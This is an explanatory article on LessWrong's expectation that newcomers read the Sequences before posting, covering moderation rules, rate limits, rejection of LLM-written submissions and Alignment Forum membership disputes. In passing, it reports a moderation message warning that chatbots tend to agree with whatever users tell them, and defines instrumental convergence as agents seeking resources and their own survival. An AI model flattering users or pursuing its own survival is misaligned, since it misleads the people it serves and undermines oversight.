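# The "lurk before posting" norm on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

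## What newcomers are asked to read, and the arguments about it

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning well and, increasingly, about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009 for people who had liked the several hundred blog posts on reasoning he had published since 2006. Those posts, known as the Sequences, are LessWrong's basic reading. The Alignment Forum is a linked site for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It admits members mainly by invitation.

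LessWrong expects newcomers to read a good deal before they write. Regulars on many forums have long told beginners to lurk, which means to read without posting. On LessWrong, newcomers who have missed the local customs tend to find out quickly, because a moderator checks each new user's first post or comment before it appears, and users vote posts and comments up or down. The running total of those votes is the writer's karma. The site shows high-scoring writing more prominently, and users with more karma can cast stronger votes.

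### An old piece of internet advice

The advice to lurk comes from Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the web. By 1990 its regulars were telling beginners to get to know a group before posting, because people normally listen to a conversation before they join in. In *Netiquette Guidelines*, a memo for the body that develops the internet's technical standards, Hambridge (1995) advised beginners to read a mailing list or newsgroup "for one to two months before you post anything" so that they could learn the group's culture.

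Lurking carried no stigma. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, notes that the term *lurker* "is not pejorative". FOLDOC, an online computing dictionary, has a 1997 entry for *lurking* that describes it as recommended etiquette for beginners, along with reading a group's answers to frequently asked questions. Indiana University's *What is a lurker?* explains that waiting helps newcomers avoid mishaps such as making a redundant comment, asking a question the regulars have answered many times, or starting a quarrel.

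Earlier users had grown up with the internet, but by 1995, when Hambridge wrote, many newcomers had not. Usenet had always had this problem each September, when first-year university students got access, annoyed other users for a while, and then either learned the customs or left. Commercial providers began selling Usenet access to the public in late 1993, AOL opened its gateway in March 1994, and newcomers began arriving steadily all year. Regulars called this Eternal September, a name that now covers any inflow of newcomers too large for a forum to teach its customs to.

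For Usenet, Hambridge asked newcomers to watch a group's current discussions for a month or two before posting. LessWrong sets no waiting period. It asks them mainly to know a fixed body of text, nearly all of it by one author and most of it older than the forum.

### How much reading

The site's official texts differ in how strongly they ask newcomers to read first. In the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, the lead moderator "strongly" encourages people to read the Sequences, comparing them to calculus at a mathematics conference, which attendees will assume others know. The moderator also calls it "usually a good idea" to spend some time on the site before writing posts, but adds that "You don't have to know every idea ever discussed on LessWrong". Even reading the guide is optional.

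One of the guide's examples of assumed knowledge gives an idea of the material. "Conservation of expected evidence" is a consequence of probability theory. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The probability someone gives a hypothesis today must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after checking for a piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. So if finding the evidence would raise their confidence in the hypothesis, not finding it must lower it. A person who takes a leaked memo as evidence of a conspiracy cannot also take the absence of any memo as evidence of a conspiracy. LessWrong users expect each other to know this rule and to notice when an argument breaks it.

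The guide is mild in tone, but further down it describes a firmer test. Moderators assess a first submission partly on whether its writer understands such fundamentals, or at least doesn't go against them. They also consider whether the writer knows about earlier discussion of the topic. The moderator says that not knowing is nothing terrible, but the submission may be rejected and the newcomer pointed to the relevant material. The bar is highest for writing about AI and much lower in the open threads, where people can ask whether LessWrong already has anything on an idea.

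Raemon, another moderator, put the demand more bluntly in April 2023, in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, which announced stricter moderation after a surge of new users. Anyone who participates is "expected to have absorbed the set of principles in The Sequences". Raemon added that people can sometimes get by in a narrow discussion and pick up the norms as they go, but that those who are collecting downvotes and haven't read the Sequences are probably missing something basic. A moderator commented under the announcement that people could absorb the concepts "either by reading the sequences or lurking a lot". Newcomers are therefore expected to know the concepts but can choose how to learn them, which is easy to miss in the short form of the advice.

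Moderators recommended a second reading list to newcomers who want to write about AI: an introductory FAQ on superintelligence, a long list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster, and a reply to it by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They also wanted newcomers to know two standard ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to want the same means, such as resources and their own survival. One moderator suggested that people whose first attempt had fallen short spend about 16 hours on background reading and then about four hours thinking about one open sub-question. The same moderator was "basically happy" to lose people with confused views who would not put in those 20 hours.

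According to the guide, the original Sequences contain roughly 700 posts, an edited version compiled in 2015 has about 400, and a selection called the Highlights has 50. *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (2011) counted 702 original posts and launched a project to repost them at one a day, which would take almost two years. A draft FAQ under the April 2023 announcement puts the core readings at "over half a million words". Reading half a million words at 250 words a minute takes a little over 33 hours.

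If that word count describes the 2015 edition, the average post has about 1,250 words and takes five minutes to read. The Highlights would then take around four hours and the original set around 58, not counting pauses to think or follow links. People who argue about "reading the Sequences" often don't say which set they mean.

Much of the content of the Sequences also exists elsewhere. The guide cites a 2014 comment in which Yudkowsky described them as 60% standard positions, 25% ideas that a determined reader could find in other places, and 15% original. Someone with a good background in probability, psychology and philosophy may already know over half of the content. That person could know what newcomers are expected to know without having read the Sequences, though they wouldn't know the names LessWrong users give to the ideas.

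### Dilution

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for strictness in an April 2009 essay on why online communities decline. He described the decline as a loop that starts when a forum with good discussion attracts a poor contributor and the quality drops slightly. If regulars feel obliged to correct the errors, the poor contributor takes over the conversation. More poor contributors join and begin talking to each other. The members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first, which lowers the quality again, and the forum then attracts even weaker newcomers.

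Yudkowsky argued in the essay that communities let this happen because they think of exclusion as censorship. He thought academics were especially prone to this mistake, since universities keep people out with fees and grades and can then praise free speech among those they admit. He wanted moderators to act sooner and ordinary users to downvote without agonizing. His evidence was his own experience of Usenet and mailing lists, and he conceded that the rationalist communities he had watched die had no karma system. He was arguing for removing bad writing, while a reading norm is meant to prevent it by getting people to prepare before they write.

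In 2012 a user called Epiphany argued that new users could harm LessWrong by outnumbering the existing ones, even though they were not bad in themselves. The site then had about 13,000 registered accounts, of which about 1,000 were active. In Epiphany's scenario, a large publication praises the site, and within a month new active users outnumber old ones two to one. Someone who makes a sensible point then gets two replies attacking a position they don't hold and a third from a person who doesn't know the subject. Karma makes the problem worse, because the newcomers win any vote on which the two groups disagree.

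The arithmetic is right, but the scenario was far from conditions at the time. It required 2,000 new active users in a month, two for every existing one, while Epiphany's own figure for registrations was about 300 a month. Even if every registrant had become active, the inflow would have had to grow nearly sevenfold. The fear was better founded by April 2023, when Raemon reported that lots of people were joining out of an interest in AI, with no particular attachment to the site's standards, and that the shift had become "much more extreme in the past few months". There are also alternatives to a reading norm. Another user suggested in 2012 that newcomers should earn 500 karma before they could vote, which would have dealt with the voting problem without requiring anyone to read a book.

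Epiphany also raised the main objection, which was that two of LessWrong's aims conflicted. The site was meant to spread good reasoning, but keeping it a carefully tended garden would exclude the people who did not yet reason well. In another 2012 thread, a lawyer who had studied mathematics only through introductory statistics and calculus made the same complaint, saying that a higher standard would improve the technical discussion but exclude people like the lawyer, who had come to learn about cognitive bias.

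Users offered several answers to this objection. One compared the site to a drumming group that runs a beginners' class separately from its performers' rehearsals. Another argued that LessWrong didn't need to convert anybody, because plenty of people already inclined to this kind of thinking had not yet found it. A simpler answer is that the norm restricts writing but not reading, so a person can learn from LessWrong for years without ever passing its tests. The objection then holds only to the extent that people learn reasoning by trying it in public and having others correct them.

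### Repetition, and what happens to critics

Repeating old debates uses up readers' time. If a comment takes one minute to read and reaches 500 people, they spend over eight hours on it in total. On those made-up numbers, a newcomer who spends 33 hours reading the Sequences and so avoids posting four useless comments saves other readers about as much time as the reading took. If the newcomer would have written good comments anyway, those 33 hours, about a working week, are lost. Raemon argued that LessWrong treats some questions as more settled than the rest of the internet does so that its users can get on to harder ones.

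A rule that only people who finish the reading may speak would select for people who agree, because someone who finds the first 50 posts unconvincing will probably not read the next 350. In 2012 one user observed that LessWrong users responded politely to intelligent criticism but rarely absorbed it, and could not recall the community ever rejecting a major point of the Sequences. In a work that long, some points should have turned out wrong. Another user argued that the posts on quantum mechanics stop before density matrices, a standard tool of the subject, and that their conclusions look arbitrary to people who know more physics. Under a crude form of the norm, a critic who knows more about a subject than the posts cover can still count as someone who hasn't done the reading.

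Raemon partly conceded the point, writing in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that there is "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and that the hazards of groupthink are obvious. A commenter on the announcement then gave the strongest defense of the norm, which is that repeating a known objection is different from challenging a basic assumption. The commenter gave two examples of repetition. One is the question of how a computer could do harm when people can just unplug it. The other is the claim that general intelligence cannot exist because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. (The usual answer is that the real world is a small and orderly part of all possible problems.) LessWrong's users have spent hundreds or thousands of hours on such points, and the commenter thought it reasonable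 to send people to read the answers. The commenter considered challenging the assumptions "good and well" and wanted moderators to make that explicit to new users.

The draft FAQ under the announcement contains similar advice that critics do best when they attack both a view and the reasons people hold it, because this shows they understand the case for it. LessWrong also lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, so a good objection can score well with people it doesn't persuade.

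This distinction is sound but hard to apply. The person who judges an objection to be a repeat usually holds the view it attacks, and a moderator with many submissions to review can mistake a new argument for an old one. The distinction also justifies less reading than the norm calls for, because challenging one assumption requires knowing only the case for that assumption, which may take three posts or ten rather than 700.

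### Customs that people pick up by watching

*Listening Before Speaking*, a LessWrong post of August 2025, compares joining the community to learning a language. It describes the author's friend "Bob", who watched English videos and television for around six years before speaking much, and who now sounds like a native speaker. An English speaker who starts speaking Spanish on the first day hears the rolled *r* as an odd English *r*, pronounces it that way, and may keep the error for good. Months of listening first would have let her learn to hear it as a separate sound. The author thinks cultures work the same way. At in-person gatherings, newcomers who have read the online material tend to fit in, while those who speak first make inferences the Sequences warn against.

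The author labels the post "anecdata and intuition", which is fair. The post is also weak as evidence because it counts any newcomer who fumbles as someone who did not listen first. A person who had read everything and still fumbled would be misclassified, so no case could count against the theory.

A commenter answered that conversation clears up confusion faster than listening does. A person confused about one deep point will usually have several smaller confusions that follow from it. At least one is likely to come up in conversation, and a good partner can trace it back to the source and supply the missing argument. Nobody would choose to learn algebraic topology by listening to lectures if they could stop a topologist and ask for definitions. The commenter also worried about an echo chamber, but granted that talking about AI risk with someone who has read the basics is more efficient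 for the commenter. Reading first is probably much less efficient for the newcomer, since the norm moves the work of explaining from regulars to newcomers.

The author replied that the post concerned socially transmitted skills, such as norms of discussion, not technical subjects like topology. People could belong to the culture and still disagree with much of what it believed. The two positions are mostly compatible, because people can learn customs by watching and ideas by talking. But the Sequences consist largely of ideas, so the language analogy, if it is right, supports a few weeks of lurking on the current forum, as Hambridge advised, better than it supports reading posts from 2006 to 2009.

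### "Read the Sequences" as an answer

The sharpest public quarrel over the norm took place in 2012, when a user complained in a post that LessWrong was not exclusive enough and half-jokingly called the site a cult that should be more cult-like. Other users did not want search engines to link LessWrong with the word "cult", so the author replaced it with "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter shifted 13 places in the alphabet. Several people pointed out that hiding the word made the site look more like a cult than using it had.

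The complaint behind the provocation was serious. The author credited the site's good discussion to the number of people who had read the Sequences, and found that most of the noise came from people who had not. The author also admitted to ignoring any discussion that contradicted the Sequences, because it took too much work to tell informed critics from people repeating a familiar mistake, and acknowledged missing good material as a result. On this view, a reading norm would help critics, because regulars could assume that anyone who objected knew the standard answer and had a reason for rejecting it.

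One supporter wrote that people should read and understand all of the Sequences or go elsewhere, but after many replies withdrew this and asked only that commenters be trying to read them. A user who was still partway through had already earned more than 1,000 karma. In a separate discussion, another reported passing 1,500 after starting with three pieces of Yudkowsky's writing. These two cases show that people could do well on LessWrong without finishing the reading, though newcomers who failed and left were not there to describe their experience. The original author also didn't mind newcomers who hadn't done the reading, provided they avoided the subjects they hadn't read about.

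The most useful suggestion in the thread was that, instead of telling people to read the Sequences, a reply should link to the post that covers the point and mention which sequence it belongs to. The newcomer then has about five minutes of reading instead of 33 hours. The person replying also commits to the claim that a particular post answers a particular error, which others can check. But a regular has to find the post, and that was still an obstacle eleven years later. Raemon wrote in 2023 that moderators kept meeting comments that lacked some LessWrong basics, but that the basics "aren't well indexed and easy to reference".

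Later advice also reduced the burden by telling newcomers that they could read the Sequences out of order. *PSA*, a post from before April 2023, draws on conversations its author sat in on between the LessWrong team and fairly new users. Many of these users vaguely intended to read the Sequences but had stalled at the size of the project because they believed the posts only worked in order. *PSA* also reports a poll of eight people who had read the Sequences, including its author. Seven said the posts work out of order, though two of them thought a single sequence might be better read straight through. The eighth thought order was necessary within a sequence but not between sequences. The poll leaves out anyone who got lost and gave up, and one commenter did find that some posts ended on cliff-hangers. Raemon still repeated the advice in the 2023 announcement, telling newcomers to begin with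 the Highlights or to pick some posts that looked fun and jump around.

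## How LessWrong screens first posts, and what its records show

LessWrong's moderators cannot check whether a newcomer has read the Sequences, so they have to judge from what the newcomer submits whether that person knows enough to take part. They already reviewed first submissions before 2023, but they approved nearly anything written in earnest. Since spring 2023 they have rejected far more.

### From first draft to decision

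People see a notice before they write a first post. The moderators describe LessWrong there as somewhere between a forum and a university or academic journal, and call a first post "a bit like an application to said university". They ask for a short, clear argument that makes its main point in the first couple of paragraphs. They also repeat the guide's warnings about poor reasoning, overlooked arguments and the higher bar for AI. A similar notice for first comments warns that many posts assume background knowledge and that most authors don't want to revisit introductory debates.

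Raemon asked for criticism of both texts in spring 2023. The part about background reading was the hardest to get right because it could easily burden newcomers. One reader soon worried that the notice would make careful people hesitate. A week after the notice went up, a moderator saw no obvious drop in the number of people submitting posts.

The moderators recommend against fiction and long manifestos as first posts mainly because these take too long to judge, which has little to do with how much the author has read. In mid-2023 they reviewed about 20 posts and comments a day from newish users, and Raemon estimated that new and downvoted users took about 20 minutes a day. If both figures describe the same work, each item got about a minute.

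A moderator who rejects a submission ticks one or more standard reasons, and the writer receives a paragraph of explanation for each, often with a personal note. Ruby, the lead moderator, published several of these paragraphs in *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023). Two of them bear directly on reading:

- **"Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content."** The moderators want good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence, or something that builds on earlier discussion. They suggest that the writer read more, starting with the site's introductory AI material.
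- **"Not addressing relevant prior discussion."** The post overlooks discussion that much of the audience already knows. This reason also covers posts that attack a position without making clear who holds it.

Ruby described 101-level AI material as questions and comments that nobody would write after reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and learning a few standard ideas. One example was asking whether a really smart AI would realize that it shouldn't be evil. Raemon drafted a list of common failures in proposals for making AI safe. One is to propose an AI that does nothing, which Raemon compared to a very expensive rock, since other people will still build AIs that do things. Another is to propose giving the AI a helpful-sounding instruction in English without explaining how to make it do what the sentence means.

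Raemon suggested that people whose AI posts had fallen short spend 20 hours reading and thinking, then write up what they had worked out, perhaps with friends in a reading group. Doing so didn't guarantee approval, but Raemon chose 20 hours as roughly the point at which a moderator could tell from someone's work whether AI safety was likely to be a good use of that person's time.

### Where rejected submissions go

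Rejected posts and comments appear on a public Rejected Content page, without the writer's username and usually with the reason. Before the page existed, moderators could approve a weak post and let users vote it down, but this wasted many people's time and left the post in search results. They could also block it privately, but then nobody outside the team could catch their mistakes. Ruby hoped the page would let moderators block posts and still have outsiders check their judgment.

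A writer who disagrees with a decision can message the moderators, raise it in an open thread, or write a post about moderation in general. Ruby offered to listen but did not promise to change anything. Ruby also argued that newcomers should now feel freer to submit, because the worst likely outcome was feedback from a moderator rather than downvotes from many people.

One user who looked through the page soon after it opened found an article in Chinese, a video message addressed to Yudkowsky, and a lot of work by cranks. The user was more torn about the amateur fiction and the 101-level questions, which they thought would be fine once a month but too much every day. They came away with more respect for the moderators.

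The moderators send people with beginners' questions to the open threads. Ruby had considered rejecting all introductory AI material, but decided that people who came for it should have "some kind of home". The threads were still running in *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, where regulars welcomed newcomers. One commenter there suggested that a person with fringe ideas read a short series on discussing politics and perhaps a post on the basics of rationalist discourse, which is much less reading than the Sequences.

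### Limits on new users

After approving a first submission, the moderators keep an eye on the next few. The site also limits how often a new user can write. Raemon set out the rules in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023), and the version dated January 2025 includes these:

| User's karma | Comments | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | 3 a day | 2 a week |
| Total of −1 or less | 1 a day | 1 every 2 weeks |
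| −15 on the last 20 posts and comments, from at least 4 downvoters | 1 every 3 days, if total karma is 500 or less | 1 a week |
| −30 on the last 20, from at least 5 downvoters, with a total of −1 or less | 1 a week, if the −30 comes from the past month | 1 every 2 weeks |

The limit on posts tightens as scores worsen, to as few as one post every four weeks. Raemon said in a later edit that the escalating limits now apply only to users whose total karma is negative.

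The notice to newcomers gives a limit of one post a week instead of two, but two is more likely to be current. The notice was developed in spring 2023, when Raemon was proposing a default of one comment a day and one post a week, according to a comment under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. The list that gives two posts a week is later and was unchanged in August 2026. Both sources give a limit of three comments a day.

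Raemon wanted the default rate limits to be loose enough that most people could get started, but tight enough that a poor writer would have to slow down and learn some of the site's norms. In a 2024 argument about moderation, a user defended rate limits by saying they might get people to lurk more and so pick up subtleties of phrasing and thought that are hard to state as rules. But the limits restrict only writing, so after a day's wait a user gets the same allowance whether or not they spent the day reading the Sequences.

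The rules can also restrict people whose work most readers like. Raemon required several downvoters so that one angry person could not restrict another user, but later found that this protection was weak. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters anyway, and after that a single strong downvote can put them over the threshold. One restricted user worked out that the way to get the restriction lifted was to write comments nobody would vote on, which would push the unpopular ones out of the last 20.

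### Why the bar rose in 2023

The surge of newcomers that Raemon announced in April 2023 came as AI was getting far more public attention. News stories linked to the site, and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* brought a spike in new users. The team debated whether the site's numbers would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year. Ruby suspected that the new arrivals were a worse fit on average. When LessWrong was obscure, people tended to find it through related blogs or AI research, so they already had something in common with its users.

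Ruby sketched a rough scale for deciding how much to reject:

| Level | What the submission is like |
|---|---|
| 7 | Work by the very top researchers |
| 6 | Work by aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people |
| 5 | Seems novel and interesting |
| 4 | Does not ask 101-level questions |
| 3 | Does not seem that wrong or confused |
| 2 | Largely well enough written, or earnest |
| 1 | Written by a human |
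| 0 | Spam |

Until then, the moderators had approved anything at level 2 or above, though they often downvoted it too. Ruby now expected to require a level between 2.5 and 4, and perhaps higher if the inflow grew. A newcomer needs to know the standard introductions to reach level 4, so the general quality standard becomes a reading requirement at roughly that level. A commenter wanted moderators to distinguish knowledgeable criticism of the 101-level material from ignorance of it, and Ruby strongly agreed.

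Ruby argued for raising the bar because of the volume of submissions. Moderators will always wrongly reject some submissions and wrongly accept others, and at a given level of skill they can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. The right balance depends on how many weak submissions arrive.

Suppose that newcomers send in 20 good and 50 weak submissions a week, and that moderators get 10% of each wrong. Readers see 18 good submissions and 5 weak ones, so 22% of what they see from newcomers is weak. If the weak submissions increase tenfold and the error rates stay the same, readers see the same 18 good submissions but 50 weak ones, and the weak share is 74%. In general, with G good and W weak submissions, a false rejection rate r and a false acceptance rate a,

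weak share = aW / (aW + (1 − r)G).

Suppose moderators set a stricter bar, accepting only 1% of the weak submissions but rejecting 40% of the good ones. Readers then see 12 good and 5 weak submissions a week, so the weak share falls to 29%, but moderators reject eight good submissions a week instead of two.

These numbers are invented. The real problem may be milder, because most of what readers see comes from established users, or worse, because a moderator with seven times as much to read will probably make more mistakes. If a high inflow justifies a high bar, the bar should come down when the inflow does. Raemon later wrote that the April spike had calmed down.

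The best count from that spring is a moderator's estimate covering a couple of weeks. The team was rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from newish users met the standard, a comment rejection rate of 75% to 82%. It was also rejecting a few posts a day. The estimate dates from around the peak of the surge, when the criteria were new, so it is a poor guide to a newcomer's chances in other years.

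### Submissions written by language models

By spring 2025 the moderators were receiving four or five posts a day written by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Later that year Raemon reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about having discovered some emergent, self-aware process while talking to a chatbot. Raemon then checked a table that a colleague had made and revised the figure to about eight a day for the previous month, up from less than one. The table left out comments, which added about 80 that month. Eight months later Raemon recalled the original report as 15 to 20 a day, so moderators' recollections are probably less reliable than their tables.

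The chatbots may have been sending these people to LessWrong. One user spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to publish such material, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions. People who arrive this way may never have read the site.

The team's first full policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), allowed people to write with AI assistance if they added significant value, vouched for everything they posted, and avoided typical chatbot style. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. A later note restricts this permission to established users and bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

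A 2026 policy required authors to put text by language models in labeled blocks, but still let them use the models for research and light editing. An automated detector now rejects posts that score above a threshold, including posts by established users, and the moderators lowered that threshold. The moderators described the rule for first-time users as close to zero AI text, and thought a first post made up mostly of labeled blocks was unlikely to be accepted. People who don't write fluent English may write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word.

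One of LessWrong's reasons for rejecting a first post is "Not obviously not Language Model", so newcomers have to make their writing look human. In the accompanying message, LessWrong warns that chatbots tend to agree with whatever a person tells them, and suggests the Highlights from the Sequences for catching up.

Fluent machine text is a particular problem for a reading norm because moderators have to judge from what newcomers write whether they have done the reading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one newcomer in five has done the reading, and that 80% of those people refer to the right earlier posts but only 10% of the others do. Then 67% of the newcomers who make such references have done the reading. If chatbots raise that 10% to 60%, the figure drops to 25%, so the same references become much weaker evidence of reading.

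The moderators' experience fits this. Habryka, who heads LessWrong, said in 2025 that relying on style had been very helpful because moderators had only a few minutes for each new user, but that style had become a much less reliable guide within a month or two. By early 2026 Raemon was seeing fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more write-ups of machine-learning experiments. These sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting or how it related to discussion on the site. The team disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

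The detector doesn't solve this problem either, because it can miss heavy use of AI when the author edits the result well. One established user said that language models had helped substantially with several of their popular posts, and a moderator replied that the detector would have flagged none of them. The moderator considered those posts fine because the author stood behind them.

LessWrong's screening spares readers many low-quality posts. The EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, chose to make such posts less visible and let readers decide whether to read AI text. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, one daily reader describes wanting to leave because of the new posts, which by that reader's rough estimate number perhaps 15 to 20 a day, mostly by brand-new users and often fully AI-generated. On LessWrong, moderators see most posts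 like these before readers do. In one argument over the policy, a moderator linked to 12 apparently AI-written submissions from the previous 12 hours and said there had been more.

### What the moderators have measured

Outsiders can do some checking on the Rejected Content page. In 2026, a user who thought the AI policy was too strict searched it and found that moderators had manually rejected posts for AI writing about 12 times in six months. LessWrong had accepted 507 posts in February alone, and the user concluded that these manual rejections came to less than 1% of posts. But the detector had made the vast majority of the rejections for AI writing, so that figure leaves most of them out. The number of automatic rejections also depends on the detector's threshold, so a rise after the moderators lowered it doesn't necessarily mean that more machine-written posts were arriving.

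The page is most useful for finding false rejections, since anyone can read a rejected post and decide that it should have been accepted. Readers can't tell from it whether the writer had done the reading, because an informed person can write a muddled post. It also leaves out people who saw the notice and gave up, and people who wrote something good because they had spent a year reading first.

In 2024 the moderator Habryka wrote, based on many hundreds of hours of giving people individual feedback, that it rarely improved their contributions much, especially the second or third time. The exceptions were teenagers and people still learning English. Habryka therefore did not consider detailed feedback workable "more than once or twice per user", and thought the team owed new users relatively little explanation.

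This is compatible with the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, which promises feedback on a rejected first submission, because that feedback is one standard paragraph rather than continued coaching. But Habryka's experience probably makes feedback look less useful than it is. People who needed a second or third round were those the first had not helped, and anyone who improved after one short note would have taken up little of Habryka's time.

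The team has even less evidence about rate limits. When a user asked in the same 2024 discussion whether the limits had improved any metrics, Habryka replied that the team had not written up any concrete findings, but that the effect seemed relatively minor and hard to separate from everything else going on. The moderators did find limits easier to impose and reverse than bans, and one said the team had become willing to act on ambiguous cases it would previously have left alone for months. That moderator wanted to know whether people who write good content now enjoy the site more and whether readers think the comment sections have improved, and thought it would probably be good to "try checking somehow".

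## Entry to the Alignment Forum, and what newcomers report

Anyone can submit a post to LessWrong, and moderators decide whether it appears. On the Alignment Forum, a small group of members can publish directly, and everyone else needs a member or an administrator to add their writing. Administrators choose members based on their record in alignment research and don't require any reading.

### How the Forum works

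The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site from around 2015 devoted to one theoretical approach to alignment. The LessWrong team announced a test version on 10 July 2018 and launched the full site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) said that open discussion had helped newcomers catch up, but that some of researchers' needs were "best met with a semi-private forum". Habryka also wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical research.

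The team connected the two sites to serve both groups. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can read it and LessWrong users can comment. Those comments stay off the Forum unless someone promotes them. LessWrong posts also need to be promoted to appear on the Forum, and a non-member whose post is promoted can answer comments on it there. The Forum has its own karma so that scores there reflect what researchers think. One LessWrong user disliked the visible ranking this created and asked the team to at least "hide our lack of worth from us".

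Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, believes the project largely worked. In a December 2025 appeal for donations, it repeated an earlier estimate that learning the field from public material in 2017 was basically impossible or took more than 200 hours, while by 2020, 20 to 30 hours with the best LessWrong content was enough for many people to get started. The appeal is not a neutral source, and the estimate concerns reading, which the Forum has never restricted.

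The Forum had 50 to 100 members at its launch, mostly researchers at organizations such as OpenAI and DeepMind and their collaborators. The administrators gave the same range three years later in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) and added that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Most contributors were therefore not members.

Moderators promoted posts less systematically than the rules suggest. One user whose work sometimes reached the Forum complained that they could not tell whether the moderators had all read a post and turned it down or had missed it. A moderator replied that the post had more likely been missed, and said they were not sure they had ever promoted a post they hadn't known about before it was published. This probably gave an advantage to people who knew a moderator.

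### What counts toward membership

According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the best way to become a member of the Alignment Forum is to write a lot of good alignment material on LessWrong and take part in discussions there. Administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work, and a job in alignment research is not enough.

One administrator said they decided whether to admit a candidate by going through the candidate's comments on Forum posts and asking, "would I reliably promote content like this?" People could also get in if the administrator recognized their name from good alignment work, or if they came to an event whose participants the team thought should be members. A new member who asked why they had been approved learned that the administrator had gone through old applications before one such event and accepted three or four people.

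The administrators do recommend that beginners read four introductory series of posts, each on a different approach to alignment, and then write up their thoughts on LessWrong. Yudkowsky's Sequences are not on the list. One reader who followed the advice literally in late 2021 started with the first series, found it a confusing introduction, and did not realize for a while that there was anything else important to read. Another pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. An administrator agreed that the list needed updating, but it still had the same four series in August 2026.

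LessWrong's reading norm still affects the Forum indirectly, because unknown researchers usually get in through LessWrong, which reviews new users' first submissions. One user thought it odd that someone might need to have read the Sequences to post about interpretability on the Alignment Forum. A member of the LessWrong team answered that basically everyone in the field had read them when the Forum began. The team member still preferred interpretability work by people who had read the Sequences, because such work draws on probability, causality and the philosophy of science. But they didn't mind where people had learned these subjects. The team member also wished that alignment researchers had another forum, and considered renaming the Alignment Forum or closing it.

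### The 2021 dispute

A doctoral student in machine learning challenged the membership system in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). The student had applied twice in 2020 and once more in the following months, and had heard nothing. A Forum member who was co-writing a review of interpretability research with the student contacted a moderator on their behalf. In April 2021, about six months after first applying, the student learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong. The review then appeared on the Forum with the student's name on it, but the student could not reply to comments there.

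The student accepted that the Forum needed a high standard but objected to how admission worked in practice. Nobody answered applications, nobody was clearly responsible for adding members, and outsiders could not find out what track record they needed to join. The student suspected that the Forum was losing useful contributors. They also worried that AI researchers, many of whom already considered the safety community fringe, would take it less seriously on learning that its main forum was effectively closed.

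Being sent to LessWrong did not solve this student's problem. They had an academic audience and did not want the review to appear only on LessWrong, which they, and probably most newcomers, saw as a forum about rationality. They also feared that LessWrong's connection to public controversies could help make AI safety a partisan issue. An administrator called the concern about public image valid, but thought the benefits of the connection outweighed it. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular users, and many of the researchers the team wanted were already checking LessWrong.

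The administrator apologized for the experience and explained that the team did not answer applications individually but used them to inform its next round of invitations. The application form did warn that the Forum accepted "very few new members". The student could not reply to comments because of a bug, which the administrator promised to fix. The administrator also told the student that they did not yet meet the standard and would need more relevant papers or very strong references, but admitted to a possible blind spot about interpretability and thought the team might later feel silly about the decision.

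The administrator's main defense was that members are more like curators than authors, because they can promote other people's writing. When the team was planning the site, almost every researcher it consulted said they would not join an open forum, given the quality of most online discussion. Non-members could comment on LessWrong, and the administrator said that good, relevant comments usually reached the Forum within a day.

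The comparison with curators explains why the team was careful about who could promote content, but not why only those people could publish directly. One member wrote in the thread that they had occasionally promoted comments but never someone else's post, and had not thought of curation as something members did. The administrator confirmed that a few users did almost all of the curation. The team could have let more researchers comment directly without letting them promote anything.

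The two sides also meant different things by "closed". The administrator considered the Forum more open than academic publishing because anyone could read it and commenting through LessWrong was easier than getting into a journal. The student meant that outsiders could not join the discussion where it was taking place, and said that getting a paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Forum. One member came to agree with the administrator that contributing was easy, but had learned only from the thread that writing on LessWrong counted as submitting to the Forum. Outsiders would have been even less likely to know this, and the member still expected academics to see the Forum as more closed.

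A person who helped design the Forum conceded that the system was not working. The designers had kept the standard for membership high, which made it hard to explain, while trying to make membership matter as little as possible. This person still worried about admitting more people, because it is much easier to let them in later than to remove them once they have joined.

### The three-day queue

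The student wanted non-members to be able to submit work directly and get a reason if the administrators declined it. The administrator resisted at first, saying that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff and that people who had spent dozens of hours on a post would resent a refusal. The student replied that anyone angered by a one-sentence reason would be angrier to get no reason.

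Later in the thread the administrator sketched a compromise, and by August 2021 the team had adopted it. A non-member could now submit a post or comment on the Forum itself. It would appear on LessWrong straight away, and within three days an administrator would accept or reject it for the Forum, explaining any rejection in at least one sentence. Reactions on LessWrong could help the administrator decide. The student had also asked for acceptance rates or examples of good enough records, but the new rules included neither.

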